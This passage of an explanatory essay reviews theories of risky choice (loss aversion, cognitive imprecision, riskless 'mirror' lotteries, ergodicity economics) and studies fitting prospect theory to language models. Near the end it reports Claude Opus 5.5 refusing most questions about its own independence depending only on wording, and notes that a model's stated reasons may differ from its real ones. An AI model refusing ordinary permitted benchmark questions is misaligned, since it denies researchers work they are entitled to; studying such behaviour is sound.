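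Loss aversion is the hardest to judge, because people can refuse the same bet for very different reasons. A tenant who has exactly enough for the rent may lose their home if they lose $100, but would gain only a few good dinners if they won it. The loss really would hurt them more than the gain would help, and expected utility theory can describe this with a utility curve that bends at the amount of the rent. Someone else may have plenty of money and still be upset by a loss for days. If the feeling is real and they give it no more weight than it deserves, it is hard to call their caution a mistake, just as with regret.

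The defence fails when the loss exists only in the description. Suppose one shop charges $100 and adds $3 for paying by card, and another charges $103 and takes off $3 for paying in cash. A customer who pays by card pays $103 in both shops, even if they resent the surcharge in the first and happily forgo the discount in the second.

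## Are the departures mistakes or sensible responses to limits?

People who give the common Allais answers may be aiming for the highest expected value, with no special taste for certainty. They may fail to choose the option that offers it because they judge amounts roughly, avoid the effort of working out each option, or follow a rule that works well elsewhere. Psychologists and economists have proposed several explanations of this kind, and each suggests a different way to judge the chooser.

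### A rough sense of amounts

People judge loudness and brightness imprecisely, and their errors grow with the size of what they are judging. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, propose that people perceive sums of money in the same way. Suppose someone must choose between a sure sum *S* and a chance *p* of winning a larger prize *R*, and wants whichever has the higher expected value.

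1. Each amount produces a mental reading. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps stand for equal ratios, the readings scatter around the true amount with standard deviation ν. They are correct on average.
2. Since any single reading may be off, the person combines it with what they know about such amounts. If the amounts they usually meet have a standard deviation of σ on the same scale, the best estimate gives the reading a weight of β = σ²/(σ² + ν²) and the typical amount a weight of 1 − β.
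3. The person multiplies the estimated prize by *p* and compares the result with the estimated sure sum.

The second step pulls both estimates towards the typical amount, and so towards each other. If the typical amount is 15 and β is 0.8, the person treats a prize of 22 as about 20.4 and a sure 10 as about 10.8, even when the readings are exactly right. A further correction multiplies both estimates equally and doesn't affect the choice. An even chance of 22 has an expected value of 11, but to this person it seems worth about 10.2, less than the 10.8 for the sure sum, so they turn the gamble down.

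Because the readings scatter, the same person will sometimes choose differently. The probability of taking the lottery is

Φ((log(*R*/*S*) − (1/β) log(1/*p*)) / (√2 ν)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Garcia (2019), in *Predicting Risk Attitudes from the Precision of Mental Magnitude Representation*, presents this formula and labels its two ingredients bias and noise. With perfect precision, β is 1 and the person takes an even chance of any prize more than twice the sure sum. With β = 0.8 the prize must be 2.38 times the sure sum before they take it more often than not. If ν is 0.4, they take an even chance of 22 over a sure 10 on 45 percent of occasions, and an even chance of 30 on 66 percent.

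Only the ratio of the amounts matters, so the person is cautious about small bets however rich they are. Rabin's theorem does not apply because this caution doesn't come from a utility curve. For losses, the same compression makes a large possible loss look closer to a small certain one, which makes the person more inclined to gamble. Khaw and colleagues regard the person's rule as the best available to someone who perceives the amounts so imprecisely.

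An expected-utility maximiser with *u*(*x*) = *x*^0.8 and no other wealth would make the choices this person usually makes. But if the person's caution comes from noisy perception, sharper perception should make them both more consistent and less cautious, while a fixed utility curve implies no link between consistency and caution. A tester who asks each question only once cannot tell the two choosers apart, and will record a preference for caution in someone who is trying to maximise expected value.

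Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, asked people what they would pay for lotteries and found prospect theory's fourfold pattern. They also found that changing the size of the prize, but not its probability, affected whether people were cautious or bold. Prospect theory's 1992 formula rules this out, because it values a one-prize lottery at the same percentage of the prize however large the prize is.

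Noise can also distort comparisons between groups. *When kids pick between gambles* (Dolan, 2026) describes a model that Cesar Chavez Padilla, James Heckman and two colleagues fitted to the choices of 2,204 Chinese fifth graders. The model separates preferences from imprecision and guessing. Children with higher IQs guessed less, but IQ had little direct effect on their preferences. Once the economists allowed for imprecision and guessing, boys came out more risk averse than girls, the reverse of the usual finding.

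### Doubt about one's own best choice

The economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber study "cognitive uncertainty", their term for people's uncertainty about which option is best for them given their preferences. In *A Note on “When Are Decisions Improvable?”* (2026), they admit that they could not themselves name an exact certainty equivalent for a 75 percent chance of $80.

Doubt about one's own valuation can produce apparent probability weighting. Suppose someone with this doubt falls back partly on a default of treating winning and losing as equally likely. If they give the stated probability a weight of 0.9 and the default a weight of 0.1, they treat a 5 percent chance as 9.5 percent and a 95 percent chance as 90.5 percent. They therefore overprice long shots and underprice near-certainties, and the effect grows with their doubt.

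This simple version does not reproduce the whole pattern. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 study, the median prices were $14 for a 5 percent chance of $100 and $78 for a 95 percent chance. A default probability of about 36 percent, with a weight of 0.29, fits both prices but implies a price of $46 for an even chance. The actual median was $36.

Researchers measure cognitive uncertainty by asking people, after each choice, how certain they are that they made their best decision. Enke and Graeber argue that people who report more doubt respond less to changes in the terms of a decision. They do not treat doubt as proof of a mistake, and the evidence supports this caution. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) asked people why they had not been fully confident. For half of the risky choices, a top-rated reason was that they could not know what they would receive.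 For just 22 percent, a top-rated reason suggested that they might have chosen badly.

Enke and Graeber repeated the survey with 206 people and added a question. When people doubted their choice mainly because the payoff was unknown, they said about three quarters of the time that this had made the best choice harder to identify. Enke and Graeber also analysed 948 problems that people had each answered five times and found that people contradicted themselves more when the lottery's payoffs varied more.

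Another result makes it harder to use doubt to detect errors. In Bernheim and colleagues' experiments, confident choosers were more likely to refuse small favourable bets and to show the common-ratio effect. Enke and Graeber reply that nobody has settled whether those two patterns are mistakes. They propose that a departure may reflect imperfect information about one's own best choice, which is neither an error nor an unusual taste. A benchmark that classifies every answer as either rational or biased leaves out this possibility.

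### Lotteries with the risk removed

To find out how much of the pattern depends on risk, the economist Ryan Oprea took the risk away. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, described each lottery as 100 boxes containing money, one of which a computer would open at random. He then offered what he calls a deterministic mirror, which consists of the same boxes but pays their average for certain. For example:

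| Boxes | Lottery | Mirror |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 with $25, 10 empty | 90% chance of $25 | $22.50 for sure |
| 10 with $25, 90 empty | 10% chance of $25 | $2.50 for sure |
| 50 with $14, 50 with −$10 | Even chance of winning $14 or losing $10 | $2 for sure |

A mirror has one correct price, whatever a person's attitude to risk. In the main experiment, 184 people valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors, in random order, by choosing between the boxes and a list of sure sums. They overpriced the mirrors of unlikely gains and underpriced the mirrors of likely ones, and the pattern reversed for losses. On average, this fourfold pattern was 97 percent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. Loss aversion was 80 percent as strong, even though turning down the mirror in the last row means giving up two dollars.

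People who showed the pattern strongly in lotteries also tended to show it strongly in mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14 percent showed it in lotteries alone. Oprea concludes that much of the pattern comes from shortcuts people use when an option's value takes effort to work out. Using four boxes instead of 100 made little difference, so hard arithmetic is not the obstacle. When he recruited students and multiplied the stakes by five, the fourfold pattern in mirrors fell to 82 percent of its strength in lotteries, and loss aversion fell to 54 percent.

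Critics argue that many participants misunderstood the mirrors. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) report that 75 percent of subjects got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among the rest, the median price for a mirror was close to its true value, while the median price for a lottery followed prospect theory. Simonsohn adds on the blog Data Colada that 21 percent of Oprea's subjects gave incoherent prices, such as a higher price for a 10 percent chance of $25 than for a 90 percent chance, compared with about 3 percent in earlier experiments.

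Oprea (2025) answers in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the questions were meant to teach. Subjects had to correct each wrong answer before continuing, and they made fewer errors as they went. He also shows that subjects who made no errors still mispriced mirrors on average, and that about three quarters of their deviations were in the direction prospect theory predicts.

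Both sides can be right about the numbers, since random answers can move an average without moving the median. If 40 out of 100 people named a random sum between nothing and $25 for the mirror worth $2.50, and the rest priced it correctly, the average would be $6.50 and nine in ten of the random answers would be too high. So a lopsided average does not show that the people who deviate share a systematic shortcut. People who are careless in one task are also likely to be careless in the other, which would produce a correlation between the tasks. Oprea, in *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, accepts that near-random answers can look like prospect theory, and says that mirrors are meant to measure this. His argument extends to older lottery experiments only if their subjects were similarly careless, but the rates of incoherent prices suggest they were much less careless.

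Bernheim and colleagues tested the misunderstanding directly, using simple choices between two options. They balanced the riskless tasks so that someone who always took the larger sum would pick the "safe" option half the time. These are the shares who chose the safe option, or its riskless counterpart:

| Version | Real risk | No risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main experiment | 76% | 64% |
| People first recorded what each option could pay | 74% | 55% |
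| The same version, choices where people mistook the riskless task for a risky one | | 71% |
| Oprea's payment rule, with a reminder that there is no risk | 76% | 53% |

People's caution about real lotteries hardly changed between versions of the experiment, but their similar caution about mirrors, which involve no chance, mostly disappeared once they understood that. The common-ratio effect followed the same pattern. Wrong answers in the comprehension quiz also predicted later misreadings, even though the answers had been corrected, which weakens Oprea's defence of his training questions. These experiments did not test the fourfold pattern or loss aversion, and other evidence on choices between two options is conflicting. Oprea cites a follow-up by Ferdinand Vieider in which people treated lotteries and mirrors almost identically, while George Wu, one of Banki's co-authors, found large differences.

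In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) accepts Oprea's basic finding but thinks it supports prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky based the value function on perception, comparing money with temperature and brightness, and never confined its principles to risk or called the results rational. Oprea agrees that the patterns are real. His claim is about how to interpret them, since we can learn little from a shortcut about which risks a person would want to take.

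Mirrors are therefore a good control for any benchmark. If a chooser values 90 boxes of $25 at $18 when the payment is certain, valuing the lottery at $18 too is not evidence of a taste for caution. If the chooser prices the mirror correctly but the lottery at $18, misjudged arithmetic cannot be the reason, and the philosophical defences of caution become relevant.

A person with a calculator, or a program that multiplies exactly, could price every mirror correctly without thinking any harder about which risks are worth taking. If the human departures come from limits on perception and effort, there is no reason to expect them in a chooser with different limits. If a chooser doesn't show them, that is then as much evidence of different limits as of greater rationality.

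### Rules that suit their surroundings

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that a decision rule should be judged by how well it performs where people use it, not by whether it is consistent with axioms. He calls a rule that does well there ecologically rational. Such a rule may ignore information, which can be an advantage. A complicated method has to estimate many quantities from past data, and it may fit chance patterns that won't recur.

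One of his favourite examples is dividing money equally among the available investments. In 2009 the economists Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared this rule with 14 methods for calculating an optimal portfolio, on seven sets of data. None of the methods consistently did better than equal division on later data. The economists estimated that the standard method would need about 3,000 months of records to beat equal division among 25 assets.

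Gigerenzer, Eduard Brandstätter and Ralph Hertwig have also proposed a rule for choosing between lotteries. For gains, the chooser first compares the worst payoffs. If these differ by at least a tenth of the largest payoff, the chooser takes the option with the better one. If not, the chooser compares the chances of the worst payoffs, and takes the option with the smaller chance if the gap is at least ten percentage points. If the gap is smaller than that, the chooser takes the option with the larger best payoff.

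In the first Allais question, A's worst payoff is nothing and B's is 2,400, so the rule selects B. In the second, the worst payoff of both options is nothing and the chances of getting it differ by one percentage point, so the rule selects C for its larger prize. Neither choice requires weighting probabilities. B's expected value is 9 lower than A's, while C has the higher expected value in its pair. Together, the two choices give up about 0.3 percent of the available expected value, a small loss given how little effort the rule takes.

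The rule does much worse when one option is far better than the other. It selects a sure 300 over a 99 percent chance of 1,000, because the worst payoffs differ by more than 100. Its inventors meant it for difficult choices between options of similar value, so its merit depends on how often people face such choices.

Gigerenzer defends some framing effects in a similar way. A doctor who says that 90 percent of patients survive an operation is often hinting that the patient should have it, and a patient who responds to the wording picks up the hint. The psychologists Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson found that people were more likely to call a glass half empty if it had started out full, so the choice of words carries information. In the disease problem the wording carried none, because the experimenters assigned it, so the subjects may have applied a sensible habit where it could not help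 them.

This approach makes a benchmark harder to build. The tester has to specify the environment, define success in it, and measure how well each rule performs there. The environment has to be set before anyone sees the choices, because a defender who picks it afterward can excuse almost any choice.

### When wealth multiplies

Physicist Ole Peters and his colleagues judge choices by how fast they make wealth grow over time, an approach they call ergodicity economics. Their argument applies when each gamble multiplies the chooser's wealth, as investment returns do. Take two gambles with equal chances, starting from 1,000 points:

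| Wealth is multiplied by | Average after one round | After one win and one loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.164 or 0.427 | 1,296 | 924 |
| 1.184 or 0.841 | 1,013 | 996 |

The first gamble has a much higher expected value. But over many rounds, wins and losses come up about equally often, and someone who keeps taking it typically loses nearly 8 percent every two rounds. The average is high because a few people have exceptional runs of wins. Someone who wants the fastest long-run growth should maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, and so takes the second gamble. If gambles add or subtract fixed amounts rather than percentages of wealth, long-run growth depends on expected value, and the same person should be risk neutral.

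In *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026) tested whether people make this switch. In Copenhagen, 58 adults without quantitative training learned what each of nine abstract images did to their points. In one session the images added or subtracted fixed amounts, and in the other they multiplied the total by factors that included those in the table. In each session, participants then chose 160 times between two pairs of images, and a coin toss decided which image in the chosen pair took effect. Their final points determined part of their pay.

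The researchers estimated each person's risk aversion on a scale where 0 means linear utility and 1 means logarithmic utility. The group estimates were 0.10 in the session where outcomes were added to wealth and 1.06 in the session where they multiplied it, close to the predicted 0 and 1. All 58 people were more risk-averse in the multiplicative session. People who were more risk-averse than others in one session also tended to be so in the other.

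Earlier evidence was weaker. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder, Rabe and colleagues, 2021) found a similar shift in 18 people, but critics, including the economists Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang, objected that the two conditions differed in more than the way wealth grew. For instance, participants might have expected to finish with different amounts. *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2022) found the shift only under time pressure. Skjold and colleagues displayed participants' wealth throughout and registered their analysis in advance, which answers some of the complaints.

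Expected wealth still complicates the interpretation, because a person's choices can shift between sessions without any change in their utility function. Suppose someone's utility is always the logarithm of their final total. If they have 1,000 points and expect no more, they regard an even chance of gaining 440.5 or losing 407 as equivalent to a sure loss of 76. If they expect to finish with about 9,000 points, they regard the same gamble as equivalent to a sure gain of 7. This person can therefore look almost risk neutral in a long game that adds points, but exactly as cautious as the growth theory predicts in a game that multiplies them.

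Economists also dispute whether long-run growth is the right standard of rationality. Paul Samuelson argued in the 1970s that a person may reasonably reject the fastest-growing strategy even over a very long horizon. It is not a logical error to accept a worse typical result for a small chance of immense wealth, or to want more safety than logarithmic utility implies. Expected utility theory permits both preferences.

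Maximising growth does not explain the Allais answers either, because a chooser who always maximises expected log wealth obeys the independence axiom, which those answers violate. Growth is still relevant to a benchmark because the choice that makes wealth grow fastest depends on whether the gamble will recur and whether the winnings will be staked again. Testers who present a single imaginary lottery specify neither.

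## What happens when language models are tested against prospect theory?

Researchers have used three main methods to test how language models choose under risk. Some give a model the questions that Kahneman and Tversky gave people and compare the answers. Others collect many choices between lotteries and fit prospect theory's formulas to them to estimate the model's loss aversion, probability weighting and other parameters. Still others look for certainty equivalents by offering the model a choice between a lottery and each of a series of sure amounts, and noting where it switches from one to the other.

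Researchers usually ask a language model each question many times, because it picks its words partly at random and its answer may change between runs. If the model chooses the sure amount in 70 runs out of 100, they often compare that with the percentage of people who chose it. But the model's 70 percent reflects variation in one model's answers, while the same percentage among people can arise even if each person is quite sure of their answer.

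Two studies from 2024 reached different conclusions. In *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues fitted prospect theory's parameters to GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro. They found human-like risk aversion, loss aversion and overweighting of small probabilities, though the degree varied widely between models. In *LLM Economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo found that models behaved neither quite like people nor quite like rational economic agents, and that most were inconsistent from one setting to the next.

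### Classic questions and new stories

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put 16 classic questions to 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, 100 times each. Six questions concern preferences, including loss aversion and probability weighting, and ten concern beliefs, such as whether a model ignores base rates. The researchers sorted each answer as rational, human-like (the irrational answer that most people give) or neither. These are the results for the four largest models, all from 2023 or 2024:

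| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers (of 6) | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

On preferences, newer models were significantly more human-like than older ones. Larger models gave significantly fewer rational answers than smaller ones, but their answers were not significantly more human-like. On beliefs, both newer and larger models were more rational. Bini and colleagues suspect that developers had trained the larger models more heavily on human feedback, which could teach a model people's preferences as well as how to respond politely.

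Bini and colleagues score answers more strictly than the axioms of expected utility require. One of their questions repeats the problem in which people either receive 1,000 and choose between a sure gain of 500 and an even chance of gaining 1,000 or nothing, or receive 2,000 and choose between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing. They count a model as rational only if it takes the sure option both times. A model that gambles both times counts as neither rational nor human-like, although a utility function that gets steeper with wealth would fit its choices. Because the options all have the same expected value, a risk-neutral chooser could give any pair of answers, including the human-like one.

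The 1979 questions also appear, with their usual answers, in many textbooks and articles, so a model may have learned the answers rather than the preferences behind them. In one experiment that hints at this, Bini and colleagues gave the models a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and told them to avoid the mistakes it described. On the three questions about prospect theory, rational answers fell by about 29 percent and human-like answers rose by about 20 percent. Asking the models to think like a rational investor worked better, though it increased rational answers to preference questions by only 4.3 percent.

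To avoid familiar questions, Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, wrote new stories, each in a version about gains and a version about losses. Every story offered three options with equal expected values. In a championship game, for example, the coach could have half a point for certain, an even chance of one point or a 25 percent chance of two. Payne tested GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. This is how often the five together took the safest option:

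| Story | Gain version | Loss version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Championship game | 89% | 8% |
| Border dispute | 68% | 25% |
| Maritime crisis | 55% | 24% |
| Business merger | 62% | 66% |
| Trade route | 82% | 88% |
| Career change | 42% | 87% |

Prospect theory predicts a lower figure in the loss column. The first three stories fit this prediction, the next two show little difference, and the last shows the opposite. When Payne removed the stories and gave GPT-4o and o3 only the mathematical structure, the effect disappeared. Payne concludes that models pick up attitudes to risk from the language that surrounds each kind of decision.

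The championship result departs less from expected utility theory than it appears to. In the gain version the game is tied with two minutes left, and in the loss version the team is 15 points behind. A coach who cares only about winning should take a sure lead when the game is tied and gamble when far behind. Even two points would not close the gap, but the story still presents the game as winnable. Because the two versions describe different situations, unlike those of the disease problem, which differ only in wording, an expected-utility maximiser could also reasonably switch from the sure option to the gamble.

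### Fitted parameters

In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the theory's formulas describe language models' choices well enough for the parameters to be meaningful. They used three series of lottery choices that Tomomi Tanaka and colleagues designed for an experiment in Vietnamese villages. They called a fit reliable if its predictions missed the actual choice shares by no more than 20 percentage points on average and scored at least 0.10 on a standard measure of improvement over random guessing, where 0 means no improvement.

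| Chooser | Value exponent | Loss aversion (λ) | Probability weighting (γ) | Reliable fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People (Tanaka and colleagues) | 0.670 | 2.630 | 0.685 | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.585 | 0.010 | 0.753 | No |
| Mistral 7B | 0.534 | 0.570 | 0.577 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.429 | 0.010 | 3.645 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.503 | 1.909 | 0.896 | No |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.598 | 1.213 | 0.867 | Yes |
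| GPT-5-Mini | 0.447 | 4.000 | 2.888 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.495 | 1.499 | 0.814 | Yes |

Two of the seven models miss the criteria, so the results don't show that prospect theory fails for language models in general. But some of the models that pass do not resemble people at all. With a γ of 2.888, GPT-5-Mini would give a 10 percent chance of the best gain a weight of about 0.001, whereas people typically give it more than 0.1. Qwen2.5 7B apparently gives losses a hundredth of the weight of gains. Its fit has the smallest error of all, under 5 points, but barely improves on guessing. One would expect this from a model that splits its answers about 70 to 30 whatever the question.

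Wang and colleagues found that larger models fit prospect theory better overall, although the middle-sized Qwen model fit worse than the small one. Replacing the stated probabilities with phrases such as "highly likely" also changed the estimates.

Their formula for predicting choices has no separate term for how consistently a model picks the option it values more, so the value exponent reflects both this consistency and the model's attitude to risk. A smaller exponent curves the value function more, but it also shrinks the difference in value between any two options, which makes the predicted choices more random. A risk-neutral model that answers erratically can therefore appear risk averse.

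For some models, researchers can avoid this problem by examining the scores behind the model's answers. A language model gives a score to every word or word fragment that could come next and converts the scores into probabilities. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) proves that this conversion has the same form as economists' standard model of noisy choice. If a model may answer only "A" or "B", the difference between the two scores measures how strongly it favours one. When A's score is higher by 1, the model chooses A 73 percent of the time at the normal randomness setting and 88 percent of the time when the setting is halved. The same preference can therefore look weaker or stronger depending on a setting the tester controls.

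Buchanan and Foster asked 12 models to choose between investments such as these:

- an expected return of 5 percent with a standard deviation of 10 percent
- an expected return of 12 percent with a standard deviation of 20 percent

Buchanan and Foster read the scores directly for models with public parameters and estimated preferences from repeated answers for the others. Every model was risk averse, though the degree varied between developers. The models ranked investments consistently and rejected dominated ones. However, the strength of their preferences could change when the researchers moved an option within the list or added a third, plainly worse option. Such changes alter the choice only when two options are close. The researchers also trained one model to adopt chosen levels of risk aversion, and it matched the targets closely, so a developer can change this trait fairly easily.

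### Reasoning models and conversational models

The fullest comparison with people comes from Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*. They gave the same questions to 360 Americans and 20 models. Seven of the models are commercial and seven have public parameters. The other six are earlier versions of Olmo 3 models, saved during training, so the 20 are not independent of one another. All the questions come from three pairs of lotteries:

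| First option | Second option | Expected values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 and 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for sure | 4,000 and 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 |

Each pair also had a version with losses instead of gains. The questions either stated the probabilities or listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. Varying the order of the options and the explanation requested brought the total to 324 questions, and each model answered each one ten times.

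Ge and colleagues then measured how closely each chooser's answers rose and fell with those of a chooser who always maximises expected value:

| Chooser | Correlation with the maximiser |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.86 to 1 |
| GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Below 0.5 |
| People | 0.14 |

Ge and colleagues call the models in the first row reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length, and those in the second row conversational models. The conversational models were slightly more like people, but none of these commercial models resembled people closely. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42.

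The researchers say the human correlation is likely low because they modelled their lotteries on classic problems in which people depart from expected value. The two expected values in the first pair also differ by about 1 percent. The low correlation therefore does not mean that people's choices are usually almost unrelated to expected value.

A low correlation with the maximiser is not evidence of irrationality either. A cautious chooser who maximises expected utility might take the sure 3,500 but otherwise agree with the maximiser on the six questions with stated probabilities, and their correlation would be only 0.71. With so few questions, one reasonable preference can lower the correlation this much.

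Ge and colleagues were surprised to find people less sensitive than conversational models to whether a question involved gains or losses. This result depends on their measure of consistency, which gives a full score to a chooser who reverses every choice when gains become losses, as a maximiser of expected value does. Someone who takes a sure gain of 3,500 and then gambles to avoid a sure loss of 3,500 also reverses, so choices that show prospect theory's reflection effect get a full score. A cautious expected-utility maximiser who takes the sure option both times scores zero for that pair. A group that splits evenly on both versions also gets a full score, and the researchers' fitted model treats people's choices between losses as close to random.

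The fitted parameters depend just as heavily on the formula. When the formula has separate decisiveness terms for gains and losses, people's answers give a value exponent of 0.87 and a γ of 0.79. These values are similar to those of most of the commercial models, and people differ from those models mainly in being less decisive. When the formula has a loss-aversion parameter and a single decisiveness term, the same answers give an exponent of 0.04 and a γ of 0.13, which would make people extremely risk averse. Both versions fit about equally well. The division between the two groups of models appears with both, so it is a safer finding than any of the estimates.

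Some models with public parameters come in matched versions, which provide evidence about why the conversational and reasoning groups differ. Qwen2.5 7B falls in the conversational group, but the version trained for mathematics falls in the reasoning group, and the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families show the same split. Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is the main reason for the split. The saved Olmo versions suggest that the split arises in the first stage of training after the base model, when a model learns from worked examples.

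Every commercial model moved further from the maximiser when shown lists of past payoffs. The shift was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek R1 but large for the conversational models and most of the smaller reasoning models with public parameters. People instead moved closer to expected value. Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models closer to the maximiser, but asking for a mathematical explanation often undid some of the gain.

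### The move towards expected value

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, followed OpenAI's models over several generations. They offered an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing against sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens, and asked each question 50 times. The tokens had no stated use. The full-size models gave these certainty equivalents:

| Model | Certainty equivalent |
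| --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.57 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9.29 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9.49 |

The gamble has an expected value of 10, but the researchers treat 9.49 as risk neutral, probably because the sure amounts rise in steps of 1. A chooser who prefers the gamble to a sure 9 but takes a sure 10, which is equally good, switches at about 9.5. The certainty equivalents of the smaller versions changed less steadily. GPT-4.1 mini's was 10.02 and GPT-5.4 nano's was 7.06, but by GPT-5.6 every size was within half a token of risk neutrality.

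GPT-4.1's result is almost exactly the value of about 7.5 that prospect theory's 1992 estimates imply for this gamble. But an expected-utility maximiser with *u*(*x*) = *x*^0.71 and no other wealth would give the same answer. Mikaelson and colleagues tested only even odds, so we can't tell from their data whether any model overweights small probabilities. Newer models may now follow expected utility, or they may only have become less cautious about coin tosses.

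Newer models also gave steadier answers. The study measures stability by how much a certainty equivalent varies, so a higher figure means a less stable model, although the text sometimes describes higher figures as more stable. Among the newest models, Claude Opus 5 varied most. Its certainty equivalent had a standard deviation of 0.312 tokens between runs, compared with 0.034 or less for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. It also differed by 1.459 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts appeared together or in separate prompts, while the other three models showed no difference.

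When the payoffs were dollars, even the steady models were not always neutral. Mikaelson and colleagues used gambles with an even chance of half or one and a half times a given average, and raised the average from $10 to $10 million. The prompt stated the expected value, so no model had to work it out. This is how far below that value each model's certainty equivalent fell:

| Model | Average of $10 | Average of $10 million |
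| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | About 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | About 5% | About 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | About 5% | About 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | About 10% | About 24% |

Two older or smaller models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 8B, stayed within 4 percent of neutrality at every level.

Caution that grows with the stakes is compatible with expected utility. A person with logarithmic utility and savings of about $6 million would match GPT-5.6 Sol at both the lowest and highest stakes. Sonnet 5 is harder to reconcile with expected utility because it values an even chance of $5 or $15 at about $9, and nobody with ordinary savings should be that cautious about such a small gamble.

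The researchers also wrote 13 realistic scenarios, again with even odds. Most of the new models stayed near expected value, but Opus 5 was strongly cautious in six of them. In one, a pension fund could take a sure return of 6 percent or an even chance of 12 or 2 percent. Opus 5 calculated that the gamble averaged 7 percent and still took the sure return, because a shortfall would hurt retired teachers. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were cautious in this scenario too.

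In another scenario, a model could make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take a gamble with equal chances of 80 or 10. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol compared the gamble's average, 45, with the sure number and chose whichever was higher. Opus 5 took the 14 and wrote that it did not value independence for its own sake. If Opus 5 does not see more independence as better, the gamble's higher average is irrelevant, and its choice is not evidence of risk aversion. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a model's explanation may not be its real reason, and they did not try to separate a model's attitude to risk from how much it values each good.

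Older models might have strayed from expected value because they miscalculated it or because they responded to details of the scenario. To find out which, the researchers had two other language models classify 13,538 answers in which an older or newer model did not choose the option with the higher expected value. Most of the tested models stated an expected value in at least 93 percent of these answers, and the figure was rarely wrong. The older models often gave more weight to the details of the scenario than to expected value. Among answers that followed expected value, the share that ignored the scenario altogether rose from 35 percent for GPT-4o to 93 percent for GPT-5.6.

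The trend has exceptions. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, departed from expected value more than its predecessor. Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many questions that the researchers left it out of the main analysis. It refused 89 percent of the questions about independence when the gamble came first and 1 percent when the sure option came first, which suggests the refusals were a reaction to wording.

### Why the results conflict

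Bini and colleagues found that newer models were more human-like, while Mikaelson and colleagues found that newer models were closer to expected value. Both findings can be right because the studies cover models from different years. Bini and colleagues tested models from before developers widely trained them to reason at length, and Ge and colleagues' matched pairs suggest that this training pushes choices towards expected value.

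A recent model can still appear risk-averse if the test leaves it little room to calculate. Buchanan and Foster limited each answer to a single token and found risk aversion throughout. Wang and colleagues let GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash reason before answering but forbade them to calculate expected values, so GPT-5-Mini's strange parameters come from a test in which it could not use its usual method. Mikaelson and colleagues tested the effect of such limits directly and found that the early OpenAI models came closer to risk neutrality when they could write out their reasoning or see all the sure amounts at once.

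However, models do not always choose according to the expected values they calculate. Payne found little connection between whether a model worked out expected values and how strongly the story affected it. The older models in Mikaelson and colleagues' study could identify the option with the higher average but often chose the other. Between 2024 and 2026, models' arithmetic seems to have changed less than their tendency to follow the results when choosing.

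A model has no obvious calculation to use when a problem doesn't state probabilities. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, gave six models and 100 people partial information about a drone flight, a hospital patient or a financial market. Each model and person first rated the danger and then picked an action. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3-Max and Grok 4.

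At the same rated level of danger, some models acted more boldly than others, and five of the six kept the same order of boldness in all three tasks. The exception was Grok 4, which was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious with patients and investments. The models also showed a narrower range of attitudes than the people did. Sun and colleagues did not test prospect theory, and a bolder model may just give less weight to the harm. But their results suggest that models which maximise expected value in lotteries may not be neutral towards risk in other tasks.

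### What broader benchmarks count as rational

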